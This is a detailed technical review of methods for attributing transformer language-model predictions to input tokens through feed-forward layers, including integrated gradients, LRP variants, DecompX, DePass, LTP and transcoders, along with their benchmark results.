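The formula multiplies the change in xᵢ by the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Kobayashi and colleagues apply it only to the activation function, because the rest of the layer already splits by token once we fix the attention weights and the standard deviations.

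The vector a feed-forward neuron receives is a sum of token contributions, so the neuron's scalar input is also a sum, s = s₁ + … + sₙ, where sⱼ is the dot product of token j's contribution with the neuron's key. The neuron's activation is g(s). The baseline sets every sⱼ to zero, and because g(0) = 0 for ReLU and GELU, the token scores add up to g(s).

For a function of a sum, the integral reduces to simple arithmetic. The gradient is g′(αs) for every token, and its average along the line is g(s)/s, so token j gets

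sⱼ · g(s)/s.

With ReLU, the factor g(s)/s is 1 when the neuron fires and 0 when it doesn't. If one token contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −1, the activation of 1 splits into 2 and −1. A GELU neuron with the same input has an activation of about 0.84, which splits into 1.68 and −0.84.

Multiplying each token's share by the neuron's value and summing over all neurons gives one vector per token. The offset b₁ also contributes to s, and its share goes into the remainder, which belongs to no token. The token vectors and the remainder add up to the layer's actual output.

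Other divisions also add up exactly, such as the Shapley–Shubik method's split of the same ReLU activation into 1.5 and −0.5. Its disagreement with integrated gradients matters more for neurons that stay off. If the tokens contribute 1 and −2, the activation is 0, and integrated gradients gives both tokens a score of 0. Shapley–Shubik gives them 0.5 and −0.5, because the second token kept the first from activating the neuron. A map based on integrated gradients misses this kind of influence in ReLU models and shows little of it in GELU models.

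*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique, but that other sets of axioms do uniquely characterize the method. Kobayashi and colleagues compared integrated gradients with Shapley values on ten short inputs to BERT-tiny, the smallest model in their study, and found similar results. For a 15-token input, computing Shapley values took more than 15 minutes, while integrated gradients took less than a second.

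### How much the map changes

Each cell of a map contains the length of the vector that one token contributes to one position. Kobayashi and colleagues made these maps at four stages of a layer: after the attention block, the feed-forward layer, the residual addition, and normalization. To compare two maps, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation ρ between corresponding cells and reported 1 − ρ, averaged over input texts. The result is 0 if the cells rank the same in both maps and 1 if the two rankings are unrelated. With four cells, swapping two adjacent ranks gives 0.2.

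They analyzed 11 masked language models, which fill in hidden words, and two causal ones, which predict the next token. The masked models were six sizes of BERT, three more copies of BERT-base trained from different random starts, and two sizes of RoBERTa. The causal models were the smallest versions of GPT-2 and OPT. The texts were 992 excerpts from Wikipedia and 872 sentences from movie reviews. These are the results for two of the models on Wikipedia, averaged over layers:

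| | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change from the feed-forward layer | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Change from layer normalization | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Where the feed-forward layer changes most | Layers 3 and 9–11 | Early layers |

Feed-forward layers change the tokens' shares, so the assumption behind rollout is false for the feed-forward layer considered by itself. Some layers change the map far more than others. The other models followed a similar pattern, with the largest changes in the middle to late layers of masked models and the early layers of causal models. The large early changes in GPT-2 fit the evidence of subject enrichment in GPT-2 XL.

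For example, when a prompt says that Tokyo is the capital of a hidden word, the feed-forward block in BERT's last layer increases the contribution of "Tokyo" to the hidden word's position. In "She loves math rather than engaging in", the feed-forward block in GPT-2's third layer increases the contribution of "rather" to the vector at "than".

The averages are harder to interpret because a rank correlation ignores size. If a token's contribution triples without overtaking another, ρ stays the same. The correlation also gives every cell equal weight, and a text of 100 tokens has 10,000 cells, most of them for tokens that contribute very little. A change of 0.21 could come mostly from reordering these small contributions, or it could include changes in which token contributes most. The two models also aren't strictly comparable. GPT-2 can't attend to later positions, so nearly half the cells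 in its maps are always zero. The calculation as Kobayashi and colleagues describe it includes these cells, which would raise the correlation and make the changes in GPT-2 look smaller.

### Which pairs of tokens the layer amplifies

To find out what the changes have in common, Kobayashi and colleagues subtracted each map before the feed-forward layer from the map after it, then averaged the differences for each pair of tokens that occurred more than once. One of the researchers sorted the 50 most amplified pairs in every layer of BERT-base and GPT-2 into categories.

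Many of the pairs are parts of the same word or phrase. In the first layer of GPT-2, they include "stud" and "ies", and "begin" and "ning". BERT's first two layers amplify pairs such as "soap" and "opera" or "Latin" and "America". In BERT's layer 11, eight of the top ten pairs consist of the same token at two different positions, such as "highway" and "highway". The pairs in late layers of GPT-2, such as "daring" and "has", are harder to interpret.

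The same person also labeled random pairs and random neighboring pairs for comparison, and these had a different mix of categories. However, only one person labeled the pairs, and the team chose the categories after looking at strongly amplified pairs. Rare pairs are also probably overrepresented at the top of such a list, because an average over two occurrences varies more than an average over two hundred.

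Feed-forward layers in BERT-base do not strengthen links between tokens mainly because the tokens often occur in the same article, sentence or 512-token passage. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two tokens occur together with how often they would by chance. Its rank correlation with the amplification scores was only 0.06 to 0.14, depending on the layer. A measure based on adjacent tokens might have explained more, since the pieces of a word or a set phrase occur next to each other, but the narrowest window tested was a whole sentence.

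### How the rest of the block cancels the change

The feed-forward layer's effect on the map mostly disappears before the block ends. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the map before the feed-forward layer with the maps at each later stage. The difference first grew large, then ended up small once they had included the residual connection and normalization. (GPT-2 normalizes before each layer instead of after it, so they used the normalization at the start of the next layer.)

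The residual connection weakens the effect by adding back the vector that bypassed the feed-forward layer. This vector is usually more than twice as long as the layer's output, so the tokens' earlier contributions dominate the sum. The bypass is weaker in layers 10 and 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer changed the contribution map most.

The outputs of the feed-forward layers have unusually large entries in a few dimensions, and the scaling weights γ of the normalization tend to be small in those same dimensions. In the layers with strong effects, the correlation between γ and the average size of the feed-forward output in each dimension was −0.45 to −0.78 in BERT-base and −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2. In the RoBERTa models it was much weaker, from 0.01 to −0.28.

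A small example shows how the two steps can cancel. Suppose that the feed-forward layer adds (9, 0) to token B's contribution and that γ is (0.1, 1). We leave out the rest of the normalization:

| | From A | Length | From B | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the feed-forward layer | (1, 4) | 4.1 | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| After the residual addition | (1, 4) | 4.1 | (10, 2) | 10.2 |
| After scaling by γ | (0.1, 4) | 4.0 | (1, 2) | 2.2 |

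B overtakes A and then falls back. Kobayashi and colleagues tested how much of the real effect arises this way by measuring lengths without the 1% of dimensions with the smallest γ, which is seven of the 768 dimensions in these models. Without them, the average change from the feed-forward layer fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

They suspect that the outliers mark possible changes to the map, and that normalization then removes most of these changes. The original figures may also partly reflect the choice to measure length. A few very large entries can dominate a vector's length, which is partly why ALTI doesn't use it. If later layers receive these dimensions only after normalization has shrunk them, 0.09 and 0.02 may be better estimates of the change that affects the rest of the model.

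In GPT-2, though, normalization changes only the copy of the stream passed to the next attention layer. The large entries remain in the stream itself for later layers, each of which has its own γ. The cancellation that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in GPT-2 therefore applies only to that attention layer's input, whereas in BERT the shrinkage affects everything that follows.

### Leaving out the layer or the whole block

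These results suggest that an attribution method may do better to omit the whole feed-forward block than only the feed-forward layer. A map that stops after attention leaves out both the large change made by the feed-forward layer and the normalization that reverses most of it, so it can end up close to the map for the complete transformer layer. A map that includes the normalization but not the feed-forward layer corrects for a change it never included. In the example, that would shrink the first dimension even though B never received the extra 9.

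Kobayashi and colleagues didn't compute a map of the second kind, and earlier evidence from GlobEnc, a method that does compute one, complicates the prediction. Including the second normalization improved GlobEnc's scores on BERT, where that step also offsets the first normalization. Those scores also combine all the layers, and small differences within each layer can grow when a method multiplies the maps together.

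The feed-forward layer can also affect a prediction even after the tokens' shares are restored. At the end of the example, A and B have nearly the lengths they started with, but the first entry of B's vector is 1, when it would have been 0.1 without the feed-forward layer. If a later layer or the unembedding uses that dimension to predict "Paris", the feed-forward layer has made B's contribution to "Paris" ten times as large, and the attention map shows almost none of this increase. The cancellation result therefore supports leaving the block out of a map of how tokens mix, but not out of an explanation of a particular prediction.

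### Integrated gradients across a whole layer

Kobayashi and colleagues hold the attention weights and the standard deviation fixed, but *LIG* lets both vary by applying integrated gradients to larger pieces of a layer. The first step scores how much each token contributes to the output of each attention head. The second scores how much each head contributes to the layer's final output, through the feed-forward layer and both normalizations. Because integrated gradients applies to a single number, both steps use the distance between the actual output vector and the output on the baseline. Multiplying the two scores and summing over heads gives a score for each token.

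The paper compares these combined scores with direct scores, computed by applying integrated gradients to the whole layer at once, on 1,700 sentences in BERT-base. Both sets of scores sum to one. The closest combination was a distance of 0.214 from the direct scores when the baseline for the whole layer was each position's own input vector, and 0.769 when the baseline was zero. For two tokens, the shares (0.80, 0.20) and (0.65, 0.35) are about 0.21 apart, while (0.80, 0.20) and (0.26, 0.74) are about 0.76 apart. *LIG* warns against ranking results across baselines, because the baseline changes the scale as well as the scores.

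The residual connection probably causes much of the gap. The combined scores cover only the path through the attention heads, whereas the direct scores with a zero baseline also include what a token passes to its own position through the residual connection. Using the position's own vector as the baseline sets that token's score to zero in both sets of scores, which removes the disagreement.

*LIG* therefore measures whether two attributions agree, not how much the feed-forward layer changes the tokens' shares. Its second step also gives each head a single score, so it can show the feed-forward layer raising one head's share relative to another's, but not raising the share of "Eiffel" relative to "Tower" if both reached the position through the same head. Kobayashi and colleagues keep a full vector for every token, so their method can detect that difference.

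### Evidence from larger models

All 13 models in the 2023 study have fewer than half a billion parameters, and Kobayashi and colleagues note that their method would be computationally demanding for models with billions. The closed formula above avoids the work of computing the integral, but the method must still carry a separate vector for every pair of tokens through every layer.

Gated layers need a different formula as well, because a neuron's coefficient is now the product of two sums. Suppose, for simplicity, that the gate uses ReLU and is open. If token j contributes aⱼ to a gate match of A and bⱼ to a key match of B, integrated gradients gives it

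½(aⱼB + bⱼA).

When one token supplies the whole gate match of 2 and another supplies the whole key match of 3, each gets half of the coefficient of 6. This convention is reasonable, but the two tokens play different roles, which the scores don't distinguish.

Research on larger models has measured whole layer outputs instead of token contributions. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared the length of each layer's output with that of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten math problems. The relative lengths of both attention and feed-forward outputs dropped around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. By the reasoning about the residual connection, most layers in the second half should hardly change the tokens' shares. But skipping a layer in the second half affected the model's predictions as much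 as skipping an earlier one, so a relatively short output can still have a large effect on the answer.

Feed-forward layers can also amplify small differences in their input. *Chaos in reason* (2026) studies this in a model with gated layers, using the Jacobian, the matrix of a layer's gradients. It reports that every feed-forward layer stretches the most sensitive direction by a factor above 1, and that the average over directions exceeds 1 in all but the first few layers. *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus, 2026) reports that in some layers of a small GPT-2-style model and of Pythia-410M, the strongest push the feed-forward layer could give any vector exceeded an upper limit on attention's push. The search covered all directions, so this result shows what the layers can do, not what they do to ordinary text. Further experiments by Maranzatto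 and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layer has such influence only in small regions.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces extreme activations in large language models to a single layer, where the feed-forward block and the normalization before it together make the first token's activations hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. A map that measured contributions by vector length before the next normalization would therefore show little except the first token.

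Some larger models also have a kind of cancellation that GPT-2 lacks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. This happened mostly in the first two thirds of the layers. The average cosine between the outputs of neighboring layers was about −0.2. At that value, if the two outputs have equal length, the second removes a fifth of the first. Both attention and feed-forward layers contribute to the correction, and in interventions, a layer corrected more when the previous one had contributed more. In these models, comparing maps within one layer could overstate the lasting effect of a feed-forward layer, because the next layer may reverse part of the change.

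## Attribution methods that include the feed-forward layer, and how they score

Kobayashi and colleagues divided each neuron's activation among the tokens one layer at a time to compare attention maps. Explaining a whole prediction requires passing credit through every feed-forward layer between the prompt and the output. Several methods now do this, and some score much better on standard tests than methods that cover only attention. But the methods also differ in other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from including the feed-forward layer.

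### Rules for passing credit through a neuron

DecompX works forward from the tokens. It keeps a separate vector for each token's contribution to each position and carries these vectors through the whole model, whereas rollout reduces them to single numbers after every layer. At the activation function f, Modarressi and colleagues replace the curve with a straight line that runs through the origin and the neuron's actual input and output. The result is the formula that Kobayashi and colleagues obtained from integrated gradients by treating the offset as one more contribution. If token j contributed sⱼ of the neuron's total input s, it gets

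sⱼ · f(s)/s.

This slope rule assumes that f passes through the origin and never decreases. GELU does decrease over part of its negative range, but Modarressi and colleagues ignore this because the values there are small.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the prediction. Researchers introduced it for image-recognition networks in 2015, and Arras and colleagues date the first version for a complete transformer to 2023. LRP starts with the logit and divides it among the entries of the last vector. It then divides each entry's share, called its relevance, among the entries of the layer below, and continues down to the tokens. For a linear step zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, input i receives

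Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ,

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. At an activation function, LRP uses the identity rule, which passes the relevance of the neuron's output to its input unchanged.

The identity rule leads to the same split as the slope rule. If a neuron's output f(s) has relevance equal to its value, the identity rule passes f(s) to the neuron's input. The linear rule then gives token j the fraction sⱼ/s of that relevance, which is sⱼ · f(s)/s.

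AttnLRP, a 2024 variant of LRP, mainly changes how attention is treated. The earlier transformer version of LRP holds the attention weights constant, so all the credit for a weighted value vector goes to the vector. AttnLRP gives half of that credit to the weight and traces that half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. A token can therefore receive credit for directing attention as well as for the content it supplies. The softmax step does not conserve relevance, so the token scores no longer add up exactly to the logit.

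Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, return to a forward pass with fixed attention weights, but they divide each neuron's activation differently. Token j's share is

exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

These shares are always positive and sum to one, so DePass also accounts for the whole activation.

### The same neuron under each rule

Consider again the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1), which needs both "Eiffel" (a = 1) and "Tower" (b = 1) to reach its activation of 1. The rules divide this activation as follows:

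| Rule | "Eiffel" | "Tower" | Offset | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope rule or LRP | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, offset held fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1 |
| DePass, offset not counted as a component | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |

The neuron's total input and its activation are both 1, so the slope is 1 and every contribution keeps its value. Integrated gradients raises the inputs for both words together from 0 to 1 while the offset stays at −1. The neuron is off for the first half of that path and has a gradient of 1 for the second half, so each word gets the average gradient, 0.5. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the end of the path, so its scores add up to twice the activation.

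For an active ReLU neuron, the slope equals the gradient, so the slope rule differs from gradient times input only because it assigns −1 to the offset. With GELU, the two rules differ even without an offset. At a total input of 1, for example, the slope is 0.84 and the gradient is 1.08.

LRP leaves the −1 with the offset, which means that its token scores sum to the logit only in a model without offsets. DecompX goes a step further and divides offsets among the tokens. In this example each word would take half of the −1 and end up with 0.5. (A real layer has thousands of neurons, and DecompX uses one set of proportions for the layer's whole offset vector, so the result for a single neuron is usually less neat.)

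It is reasonable to give each word a score of 1, which correctly predicts the effect of removing that word alone, or a score of 0.5, which splits the effect of removing both words equally between them.

Some differences between the rules are harder to justify as convention. If one token contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −1, the slope rule gives them 2 and −1, while DePass gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Removing the second token would double the activation, so DePass gives positive credit to a token that lowers it. DePass also gives credit to tokens that contribute nothing, because exp(0) is 1. If one token contributes 2 and 99 others contribute 0, the token that activates the neuron gets only about 7% of the activation.

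Yet the softmax rule did better than a proportional rule when Hong and colleagues tried both in DePass and changed nothing else. The proportional rule is apparently the same as DecompX's slope. They used Llama 2 7B and Known 1000, the set of factual prompts from Meng and colleagues' causal tracing work. Removing the top-ranked tenth of the tokens changed the probability of the right answer by 80.8% under the softmax rule and by 59.4% under the proportional rule. When they kept only the top half of the tokens, the softmax ranking also preserved more of the original probability.

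A possible reason is that the slope rule can produce large scores that cancel. If two tokens contribute 50 and −49 to a neuron, its activation is only 1, but the tokens still get scores of 50 and −49. A few such neurons could dominate the ranking. Softmax shares avoid this because they never exceed the activation. A rule can therefore be inaccurate for individual neurons and still produce a better ranking of the tokens.

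### Adding the layer to GlobEnc, and DecompX's other changes

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT models trained to classify text. They ranked the tokens of each input, replaced the top K% with BERT's mask token, and recorded how far the probability of the originally predicted class ŷ fell. The average over N inputs is called AOPC, for area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC(K) = (1/N) Σᵢ [p(ŷ | xᵢ) − p(ŷ | xᵢ with K% masked)].

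They then averaged the results over several values of K. A higher AOPC means that the method found tokens the prediction depended on.

The team also added the feed-forward layer to GlobEnc, their earlier method based on rollout. This is the most direct measurement of what including the layer is worth. The four datasets are SST-2 (the sentiment of movie reviews), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and HateXplain (hate speech):

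| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the feed-forward layer | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

Adding the feed-forward layer to GlobEnc improved its scores on all four datasets, but not by much. It closed 17% of the gap between GlobEnc and DecompX on MNLI, 11% on QNLI, 6% on SST-2 and 2% on HateXplain. ALTI, which leaves the feed-forward layer out, still scored higher than the extended GlobEnc on three of the four datasets.

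These figures may understate the layer's importance, because rollout discards the vectors that show which token a neuron responds to. Removing the feed-forward layer from the full DecompX significantly lowered its AOPC, which is consistent with this explanation.

Two other changes explain much of DecompX's lead. DecompX carries vectors through the model, and this beat GlobEnc even without feed-forward layers and offsets. It also includes the classification head, the small network that turns BERT's final vector into a score for each class. Removing that head hurt DecompX more than removing the feed-forward layers did.

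The classification head matters partly because it gives the scores a sign. In an MNLI example where BERT predicted that one sentence follows from the other, GlobEnc and ALTI gave high scores to the words "or bolted", which were evidence for a different class, contradiction. Masking evidence against the prediction tends to raise the probability of the predicted class, which lowers AOPC. GlobEnc and ALTI cannot tell supporting words from opposing ones. The gradient methods, as Modarressi and colleagues ran them, couldn't either, because they scored each token by the length of a vector. DecompX was therefore the only method in the table with signed scores, an advantage that is not specific to feed-forward layers.

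### Finding the subject of a verb

Masking tests judge an explanation by how the model's output changes. Arras and colleagues instead compared explanations with a known right answer. They collected about 29,000 real sentences in which the next word is a verb and used each method to explain why the model preferred the singular or the plural form. The right answer is the verb's subject, which a grammar parser identified.

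Their main measures include the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). If the highest-ranked token of the subject comes first in the method's list, the sentence scores 1. If it comes second, the sentence scores ½, and so on. ALTI-Logit stops at feed-forward layers, while LRP and AttnLRP trace through them:

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
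| LRP | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient times input | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit led on both GPT-2 models, though it should have trailed both versions of LRP on every model if tracing feed-forward layers mattered most. The best comparison is with plain LRP, because both methods hold the attention weights and the normalization divisor constant. ALTI-Logit had a higher MRR than plain LRP on three of the four models.

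AttnLRP's clear lead on the Llama models is also weak evidence for including the feed-forward layer. Plain LRP traces through that layer too, but it scored 0.533 on Llama 3.2 1B, where AttnLRP scored 0.814. The difference must come from how the two methods handle products and the softmax, which are mostly in attention. Llama's gated neurons also contain a product, so part of the difference could come from its feed-forward layers. But AttnLRP also beat LRP on BERT, by 0.705 to 0.637 on the base model, and gates can't explain that difference because BERT has none.

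ALTI-Logit may have lost points on Llama for an unrelated reason. In the example heatmaps from the 1B model, it gave high scores to both the subject and the special token that marks the beginning of the text. If that token ranks first, the subject can score at most ½. Arras and colleagues say they do not yet understand why the results vary so much between model families.

The ranking also depends on the measure. On GPT-2 small, LRP had a lower MRR than ALTI-Logit but placed a slightly larger share of its positive relevance on the subject (0.367 against 0.342). An earlier version of this benchmark treated the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when it belonged to another verb. Correcting that error raised ALTI-Logit's MRR on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81, a larger change than most of the differences between methods.

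Because verb agreement depends so much on attention, prompts that require recalling a stored fact are a better test of how much attribution methods miss when they skip the feed-forward layer.

### Facts, passages and reviews

In 2026, Jantsch and colleagues tested their method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), on all three kinds of text. LTP works backward like LRP, but it passes down a direction. It starts with the answer token's column of the unembedding, which is the direction that raises the answer's logit. It then uses a linear approximation of the model's computation on that prompt to find, for each layer and position, the direction that would have the same effect on that logit. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the direction that reaches its position.

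At a gated neuron, LTP gives half of the credit to the gate and half to the key, and applies the slope rule to the gate. If token j contributes aⱼ to a gate match of A and bⱼ to a key match of B, it gets

½ [aⱼ · (SiLU(A)/A) · B + bⱼ · SiLU(A)].

This is the formula that integrated gradients gave for gated layers if an open ReLU gate replaces SiLU. In attention, the values get half of the credit, and the queries and keys get a quarter each.

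To score a ranking, Jantsch and colleagues measured how much of the answer's probability remained when they zeroed the top-ranked embeddings, and then when they kept only those. The total score is the average probability in the second test minus the average in the first, so higher is better. The tests were Known 1000, SQuAD v2.0 (questions about a passage that contains the answer) and IMDb (the sentiment of movie reviews). These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

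| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention weights, mean | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

On SQuAD, LTP hardly improved on mean attention weights, which ignore the feed-forward layers and much else. That makes sense if the model mostly copies the answer from the passage. The gap was much larger on the factual prompts, where the answer has to come from the model's parameters. LTP scored 28.1 there, and the best attention method scored 19.6. We would expect this pattern if tracing feed-forward layers mattered most for stored knowledge.

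But DePass traces through feed-forward layers too, and it did worse than attention weights on all three tests. Across the five models with gated layers, it beat last-layer attention on Known 1000 only in Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B. In Qwen3 4B it also beat LTP, by 20.5 to 15.8. So including the feed-forward layer does not guarantee a good score. Unlike DePass, LTP also assigns credit to queries and keys, so its success on facts could come from attention. The comparison left out LRP and AttnLRP, although LTP takes its treatment of the softmax from AttnLRP.

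Jantsch and colleagues varied the feed-forward rule by itself on the IMDb reviews. LTP scored 38.3 with credit split equally between gate and key, 32.4 with all of it given to the gate, and 26.2 with all of it given to the key. (The main comparison gave 30.2, so this experiment appears to have used a different setup.) The treatment of attention mattered far more. Giving all of attention's credit to the values lowered the score to 28.4, and giving it all to the queries and keys lowered it to 6.8. All of these variants include the feed-forward layer, so the results don't show how LTP would score without it.

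Speed is a practical reason to prefer a backward method. DePass carries a separate component for every token it scores, while LTP needs one forward and one backward pass regardless of the number of tokens. On SQuAD with Llama 3.1 8B, LTP took 129 seconds and DePass took about 5,450.

### When the same test gives opposite answers

Hong and colleagues and Jantsch and colleagues both ran DePass on the chat version of Llama 2 7B with Known 1000. Hong and colleagues found that removing DePass's top tokens lowered the answer's probability more than removing those ranked highest by attention weights. Jantsch and colleagues found the reverse, so the ranking of the two methods evidently isn't robust. One visible difference between the tests is that Hong and colleagues deleted the tokens and joined the rest into a new prompt, whereas Jantsch and colleagues kept every position and set embeddings to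 zero. The two groups may also have selected different prompts or implemented the methods differently.

*ICE* (2026) found the same kind of sensitivity when it tested attributions on seven language models. On short movie reviews, explanations looked more faithful when tokens were deleted than when they were removed the other way, but on long reviews they looked less faithful in most of the models. In 18 of 56 settings with tokens deleted from English text, the explanations lost more comparisons than they won. Most of these failures came from gradient-based scores, which often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes more generally that faithfulness tests are proxies with different assumptions, so their results can change with the task and the model.

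One response is to choose the attribution rules for each model by experiment. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) does this for transformers trained on gene activity. The researchers masked genes in order of relevance and kept the combination of LRP rules that scored best for each architecture. This is sensible for finding influential genes, but the masking score is independent evidence for the chosen rules only if the researchers measure it again on data they didn't use to choose them.

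A method can also score well on masking tests by finding what raises the answer's probability, which is different from describing how the model reached the answer. Jantsch and colleagues ranked attention heads and feed-forward neurons with LTP and ran Llama 3.1 8B with only the top-ranked ones. On Known 1000, the trimmed model recovered an average of 123.5% of the answer's original probability, because the ranking had left out parts of the model that lowered that probability.

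### What a correct list of tokens can establish

Tests with a known answer avoid the problem of damaged prompts, but they assume that the model uses the cue that people would use. A model might instead choose a plural verb because of another plural noun nearby, and a faithful explanation would lose points for identifying that noun. In GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral models, *ICE* found no correlation between how faithful attributions were and how well they agreed with human judgments of which words mattered.

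A stronger test would use a model whose workings are known in advance. Arras and colleagues suggest synthetic tasks and models of this kind for future work. To test the feed-forward layer, a researcher could build a small transformer and set by hand the facts that this layer stores. The researcher would then know which token triggers each stored answer and could check whether an attribution method finds that token.

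An attribution can be useful without passing every such test. Hong and colleagues used DePass to help models resist false statements in their prompts. They trained a simple classifier to recognize untruthful content in a model's internal vectors, used DePass to trace the classifier's signal back to the tokens responsible, and masked those tokens. Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.6% of CounterFact questions correctly, but only 3.3% when the prompt contained a false statement. Masking with DePass brought accuracy back to 59.2%, while an earlier method, which masked the tokens whose own vectors looked untruthful, brought it back to only 16.0%. On TruthfulQA, another set of questions, the earlier method did better in both Qwen2 models. Tracing the signal back to its source usually helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from tracing it through feed-forward layers.

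Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary benchmark failures of small Qwen3 models in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They explained the difference in logits between the wrong token the model produced and a better alternative, then counted how many top-ranked tokens they had to mask before the model dropped the wrong one. Across 60 failures, they had to mask an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with the earlier transformer version of LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. In one case, the model used a comma although the prompt had forbidden commas. Both versions of LRP gave high scores to words such as "not allowed" and "commas", while plain gradients gave high scores to "Japan" and "Shakespearean", which described the requested text.

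The gap between the two LRP versions was far smaller here than on verb agreement in Llama. Both versions trace through the feed-forward layers, so the study can't show what including those layers adds. The sample is also selective, because Tan and colleagues kept only the failures that replacing one token could correct, which were 17% to 41% of them, depending on the benchmark.

Even an accurate attribution to input tokens leaves out what the model's weights contributed. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Hong and colleagues divide the whole logit of "Paris", about 17.1, among the tokens and credit none of it to the weights. "Capital" gets 8.9, "France" gets 5.1, and the other tokens share the rest. This is still more informative than attention rollout, which gives all five words the same score.

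The omission matters most when the model has to calculate. Tan and colleagues could not explain many failures on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, even after tracing relevance through the hidden vectors of every layer. In one, the model had correctly written 1.0175 to the power of 20 as about 1.4, but then produced 0 as the next digit instead of 1, although the text contained all the numbers it needed. They suggest that explaining the error may require following the calculation through individual neurons.

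## Tracing a prediction through feed-forward neurons and learned features

Token scores show which words in a prompt mattered, but not what the model did with them. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have retrieved Texas first and then its capital, or it may have a stored association that leads directly from Dallas to Austin. An accurate token attribution could give "Dallas" the same score in both cases. To tell them apart, we need to know which units inside the feed-forward layers were involved and which units activate which. A circuit is a set of connected units that produces a particular behavior.

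### Transcoders

In 2024, most researchers considered individual neurons too polysemantic to use as units for tracing a prediction. Features from sparse autoencoders seemed easier to interpret, but they are hard to connect across a feed-forward layer, because each feature usually combines many neurons and each neuron has its own nonlinearity. A gradient can measure how much one feature affects another on a given prompt, but the effect may be different on another prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish last names that activates another feature after the layer. From one prompt, we can't tell whether English last names would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish ones always do.

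Their solution is to replace the layer with a transcoder, which has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but learns to produce the feed-forward layer's output from its input x. Training therefore minimizes

‖FF(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and zᵢ is the activation of feature i, which has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. An early feature writes its value into the residual stream, and the key of a later feature reads it. Leaving out normalization, feature i therefore contributes

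zᵢ (vᵢ·kⱼ)

to the input of a later feature j at the same position. If zᵢ is 3 and vᵢ·kⱼ is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5. On another prompt zᵢ might be 1, which would lower the contribution to 0.5, but the connection strength vᵢ·kⱼ depends only on the weights and stays the same. When the two features are at different positions, an attention head has to carry the value across, so the contribution also depends on the head's value and output matrices and on its attention weight for that prompt.

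Replacing vᵢ with a token's embedding shows how strongly that token directly excites a feature. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames. Researchers can interpret a later feature by following its strongest connections back to features like this one.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by trying to identify features without reading any text that activated them. One feature in the ninth layer received input from earlier features for an opening parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon, in that order. They guessed that it fires on semicolons in citations, and the texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is better evidence than a label based on top texts alone, because they guessed before seeing the texts.

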